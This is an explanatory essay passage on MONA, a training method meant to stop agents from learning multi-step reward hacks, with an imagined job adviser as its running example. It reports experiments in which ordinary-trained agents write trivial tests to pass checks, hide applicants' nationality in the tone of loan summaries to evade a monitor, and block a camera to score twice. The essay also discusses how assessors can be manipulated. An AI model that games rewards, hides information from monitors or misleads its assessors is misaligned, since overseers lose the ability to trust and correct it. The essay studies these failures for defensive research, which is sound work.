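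Suppose the adviser first helps the bookkeeper list what she wants from a job and then recommends one. It could help her write a complete list, or a slanted one that leaves out pay so that the family firm is sure to look good. The assessor gives the complete list 0.6 and the slanted list 0.5, because the slanted one seems a little thin. The recommendation earns 0.7 after the complete list and 0.9 after the slanted one. Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 adds the two scores, so it trains the adviser to write the slanted list, which totals 1.4 against 1.3. MONA uses only the score for the list itself, so it trains the adviser to write the complete one without the assessor having to discover the trick.

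The approval can come from a written rule, a reward model, human scores or an AI judge. Producing it can involve a lot of work, such as running a prediction market or a research project on a single action, and the agent may explain its reasons first. But the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Shah would relax this slightly for an agent that uses a computer, letting the assessor see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many silly errors at little risk.

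Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore still gains by misleading the assessor about the current action. They also prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert on that reward, so it can in principle surpass the people it learns from.

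Approving actions in advance does not guarantee safe behaviour. A series of steps that each look best to the assessor may still end badly. Shah and Ngo also agreed that a system trained one step at a time may still plan many steps ahead, and it could have aims that the training never rewarded.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could earn a high reward through an unwanted multi-step plan. In the two that used language models, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same reward at every step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

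In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, with no instruction to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with separate tests that the agent never saw.

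Over ten runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The agent earned a high measured reward but did poorly on the hidden tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward but much better programs. The researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

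Filan asked why MONA would avoid trivial tests if they were just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores despite its instructions, as a human assessor would. The team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. In that version, MONA's reward wouldn't discourage trivial tests, and the result would depend on what the model tended to write before training.

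The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

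The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change didn't affect its performance. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information, so the hiding wasn't simply a response to the penalty. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

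The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. It earned 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, and could add random errors to imitate a worse assessor.

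*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from DeepMind's published data on a neural network agent. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started one MONA agent from a policy that always cheated, and it learned to stop.

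### What MONA gave up

Losing some of the reward did no harm. In the programming test, MONA scored lower only on the tests the agent wrote itself, and in Camera Dropbox it gave up the reward for putting a second box in the hole, which nobody wanted. In the loan test it did lose accuracy, since the best honest policy was wrong 30% of the time, but Farquhar and colleagues think that accuracy is worth giving up to ignore nationality.

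When the researchers added large errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task reliably. A version of MONA allows this by passing rewards back over a limited number of steps. A longer limit generally improved performance but also made cheating more likely. If cheating required more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead, but in real tasks nobody knows in advance how many steps successful cheating takes.

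The three environments also offered an obvious way to cheat, and MONA should perform best in such cases. In a fourth environment, two agents bidding against each other in auctions could have colluded, but they didn't settle into collusion under either method, so the test was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can still usually find and correct cheating in those.

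### Actions that work for unknown reasons

Approving actions in advance could reduce performance much more where good actions are hard to explain. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning this move, because an assessor would not have approved it in advance.

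Paul Christiano has argued that many actions may have good consequences for reasons that are very hard to find. A system that may take only actions its assessor understands cannot take them. More capable AI helpers might eventually find the explanations, but by then the system will have discovered other useful actions that are even harder to explain. Christiano thinks it plausible that people also rely heavily on regularities they can't explain.

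The job adviser might discover that former restaurant managers are unusually happy in hospital finance departments. If 70% of them are glad they took such jobs and 60% are glad they went elsewhere, the adviser would help them considerably by recommending hospitals. But an expert who sees no reason for the pattern would score both kinds of job equally, so training would not teach the adviser to prefer the hospital jobs.

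Wei Dai asked why the assessor couldn't approve such an action on its track record, without knowing why it works. Dai guessed that the problem was memory, since the trained system has learned from thousands of past cases while the assessor starts each one with the same knowledge. If so, developers could show the assessor the past cases.

Christiano answered that this raised several problems, and questioned what it means to accept only actions that one understands. The assessor understands only some of any action's consequences. The others may be harmful, and he can't penalise an action that is unacceptable for a reason he can't see. Dai then suggested that the assessor ask how much he would approve of the action if he had thought of it himself. Dai also saw a possible problem with this, which is that a system's proposals, unlike a person's own ideas, might be chosen to exploit what the person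 fails to foresee.

A track record also takes time to collect. By the earlier calculation, the developers need about 350 judged cases of each kind to detect a difference between 70% and 60%, and the person in each case must spend a year in the job before the case can be judged. Someone must therefore wait for results before approval can be based on a record.

Asking the system to justify itself is less helpful than it might seem. In the *Appendices* to Cotra's essay on training with human feedback, published on Cold Takes, she accepts that justification works well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy and decisive. But in policy or economics, the most persuasive argument may not be the most correct. If the medieval Church had trained an AI system, she suggests, its assessors would have rewarded arguments from scripture, so the system would have learned to supply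 them. She also warns that acquiring knowledge may be much easier than explaining it to people, which would tempt developers to skip the explanation.

### The two methods on the job adviser

| | Advance approval | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor must know | What each job will probably be like for this person | How her year went, and how much the advice had to do with it |
| Time before training can use the score | Hours or days | A year |
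| Errors it lets through | Mistaken beliefs the experts share, and neglect of good advice they can't explain | Luck, faulty memory, and harm nobody has noticed yet |
| How the system can game it | By making the advice look sound to the expert | By influencing the person, her evidence or her wishes during the year |

Approving actions in advance makes training much faster. If a panel of experts returned each batch of judgements in an hour, training DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take about 14 months, compared with 10,400 years if every step required a year's wait. A reward model trained on the experts' judgements would shorten the 14 months further.

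Expert approval also avoids the randomness of individual outcomes. An expert who correctly believes that 70% of people will be glad they took a certain job can say so at once, without following 350 of them. But if he wrongly believes that family firms suit nearly everyone, he will repeat the mistake in every case. Collecting more of his approvals won't reveal the mistake, but disappointed employees could reveal it a year later.

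The larger each step is, the more room the system has to game advance approval. If the whole first conversation counts as one step, the adviser can flatter, select facts and exaggerate within it, and MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an assessor can evaluate accurately, and expect cheating within one step to be easier to catch. For the adviser, a step might be one message. The expert would then have to judge whether a question about commuting was good before seeing where it led.

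### Supervising the process or the outcome

Before MONA, researchers had discussed the related choice of whether to supervise how an AI system reaches its results or only the results. In 2022 Ought argued for supervising the process, and Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematical word problems. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Lightman and colleagues showed in 2023 that feedback on every step of a mathematical solution worked better than feedback on the final answer.

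That debate was about what to score. MONA also stops later rewards from being passed back to earlier steps, which can happen even when developers score every step. The ordinary agents in the programming and loan tests cheated despite step-by-step supervision, because later rewards were still passed back.

Recent surveys seem to disagree about which kind of feedback is safer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates models that score final outcomes as the most resistant to reward hacking, and warns that models that score steps can end up favouring length. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) praises outcome rewards as cheap and reliable. Both judgements are based on tasks whose answers a program can verify. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final state of a long task lets agents discover bad shortcuts along the way. The job adviser's task is long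 and has no verifiable answer, so the favourable ratings of outcome rewards hardly apply to it.

Experiments with programming agents show that judging by results can miss attempted shortcuts. *hacktrace* (2026) trained detectors to recognise shortcuts in problems where the agent could edit the tests. Some detectors were trained on whether a shortcut had succeeded, others on whether the agent had tried one. Each score is the chance that a detector ranks a shortcut above honest work, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors trained on success scored 0.88 to 0.99 at finding successful shortcuts but only 0.13 to 0.65 at finding attempts. Those trained on attempts scored 0.96 to 0.998 at finding attempts. There were only 333 successes, most of them on three problems, but the gap remained when the researchers matched the range of problems. By analogy, the developers would learn little from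 later assessments about reckless career advice that happened to turn out well.

Step-by-step scores can also steer a system away from the best result. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that maximising these scores is guaranteed to produce the best outcome only if the actions that lead to it have a higher total score than any others. Suppose the bookkeeper would later rate the job at the insurer 7 and the one at the family firm 6.5. If experts score the two recommendations equally, training may settle on either, and if they score the family firm higher, it will settle on the worse job. The paper also describes extra rewards for intermediate steps that don't change which actions are best. These could speed up learning from results, but if manipulating the bookkeeper is the best way to get a high later rating, it will still be the best way after the developers add them.

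### Training the approvers on later results

One compromise is to let the experts, or a model that imitates them, learn from what happened to earlier clients. They would still score each new piece of advice immediately, and its own result would never change that score.

Models can learn something about judging individual steps from feedback on results alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that AI judges rewarded only for a correct verdict on a whole piece of work became better at locating the first faulty step. On agent tasks, accuracy rose by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for two models trained to reason at length, and by 2.5 for one that wasn't. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics, partly because agents often fail by leaving something out. For example, a judge trained this way might miss that the job adviser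 never asked whether the training course had funding.

But the incentive created by the late reward can return through an approver that has learned from past results. Suppose last year's ratings were half a point higher from people whom the adviser had told to expect doubts in the autumn. A model fitted to those ratings will score that remark half a point higher, and training will make it more common within days. If the model also learns which actions in April usually precede high ratings in March, it will give those actions the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah therefore exclude step rewards that developers work out backwards from results.

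Ngo made a similar point about an assessor who approves each action after seeing everything that happened. If the first ten actions mislead him into admiring the result, he will approve all ten, and so pass the reward for that result back to the actions that misled him.

Farquhar and colleagues observed the problem in the loan test. Instead of basing the agent's reward on approval of its summary, they based it on the result of giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model that made the decisions. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to steer the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. They take this as a warning about feedback based on hindsight, including RLHS. However, RLHS addresses exaggeration within a single conversation, which MONA does not.

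The researchers expect safety to decline as approval depends more on results. The safest assessor approves an action only if it would help the assessor finish the task. A less restrictive assessor predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, as in the main experiments. Prediction markets allow more strategies but add a risk, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling anybody. Approval based on simulated results is the next step in this expected decline. An assessor who waits for the real result and uses it as the approval recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

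Heath began to test this with approval learned from recorded episodes of Camera Dropbox. One model predicted the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it was part of cheating. The reward was the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
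| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and it failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. He ran most settings only once. The approval models also learned from episodes already marked as cheating, and developers who could mark such episodes reliably would have less need of MONA.

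A reader of the blog post suggested another mixture, in which a trusted weaker model makes the decisions and a stronger model is rewarded for advice the weaker one approves. The reply was that if developers also train the weaker model on results, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger one proposes and no longer restrain it. A human expert whose pay depended on clients' later ratings might come to defer to the stronger model in the same way.

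The incentive is weaker if the experts learn facts about jobs instead of scores for advice. They could learn from follow-up messages how often promised training courses take place, or how many start-ups close within a year. An expert who knew that a third of start-ups close within a year would approve fewer recommendations of them, and the adviser could do little to change that figure. The expert could also see that people who had been told to expect doubts gave higher ratings, ask whether their jobs were any better, and decline to reward the remark.

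The developers could go further and collect those facts only from people whom the adviser had never advised. The adviser's behaviour then couldn't affect what the experts learned, so this part of the process would be uninfluenceable. But people without the adviser mostly take jobs people already think of taking. If few restaurant managers go into hospital finance unprompted, the experts won't discover that those who do are happy there.
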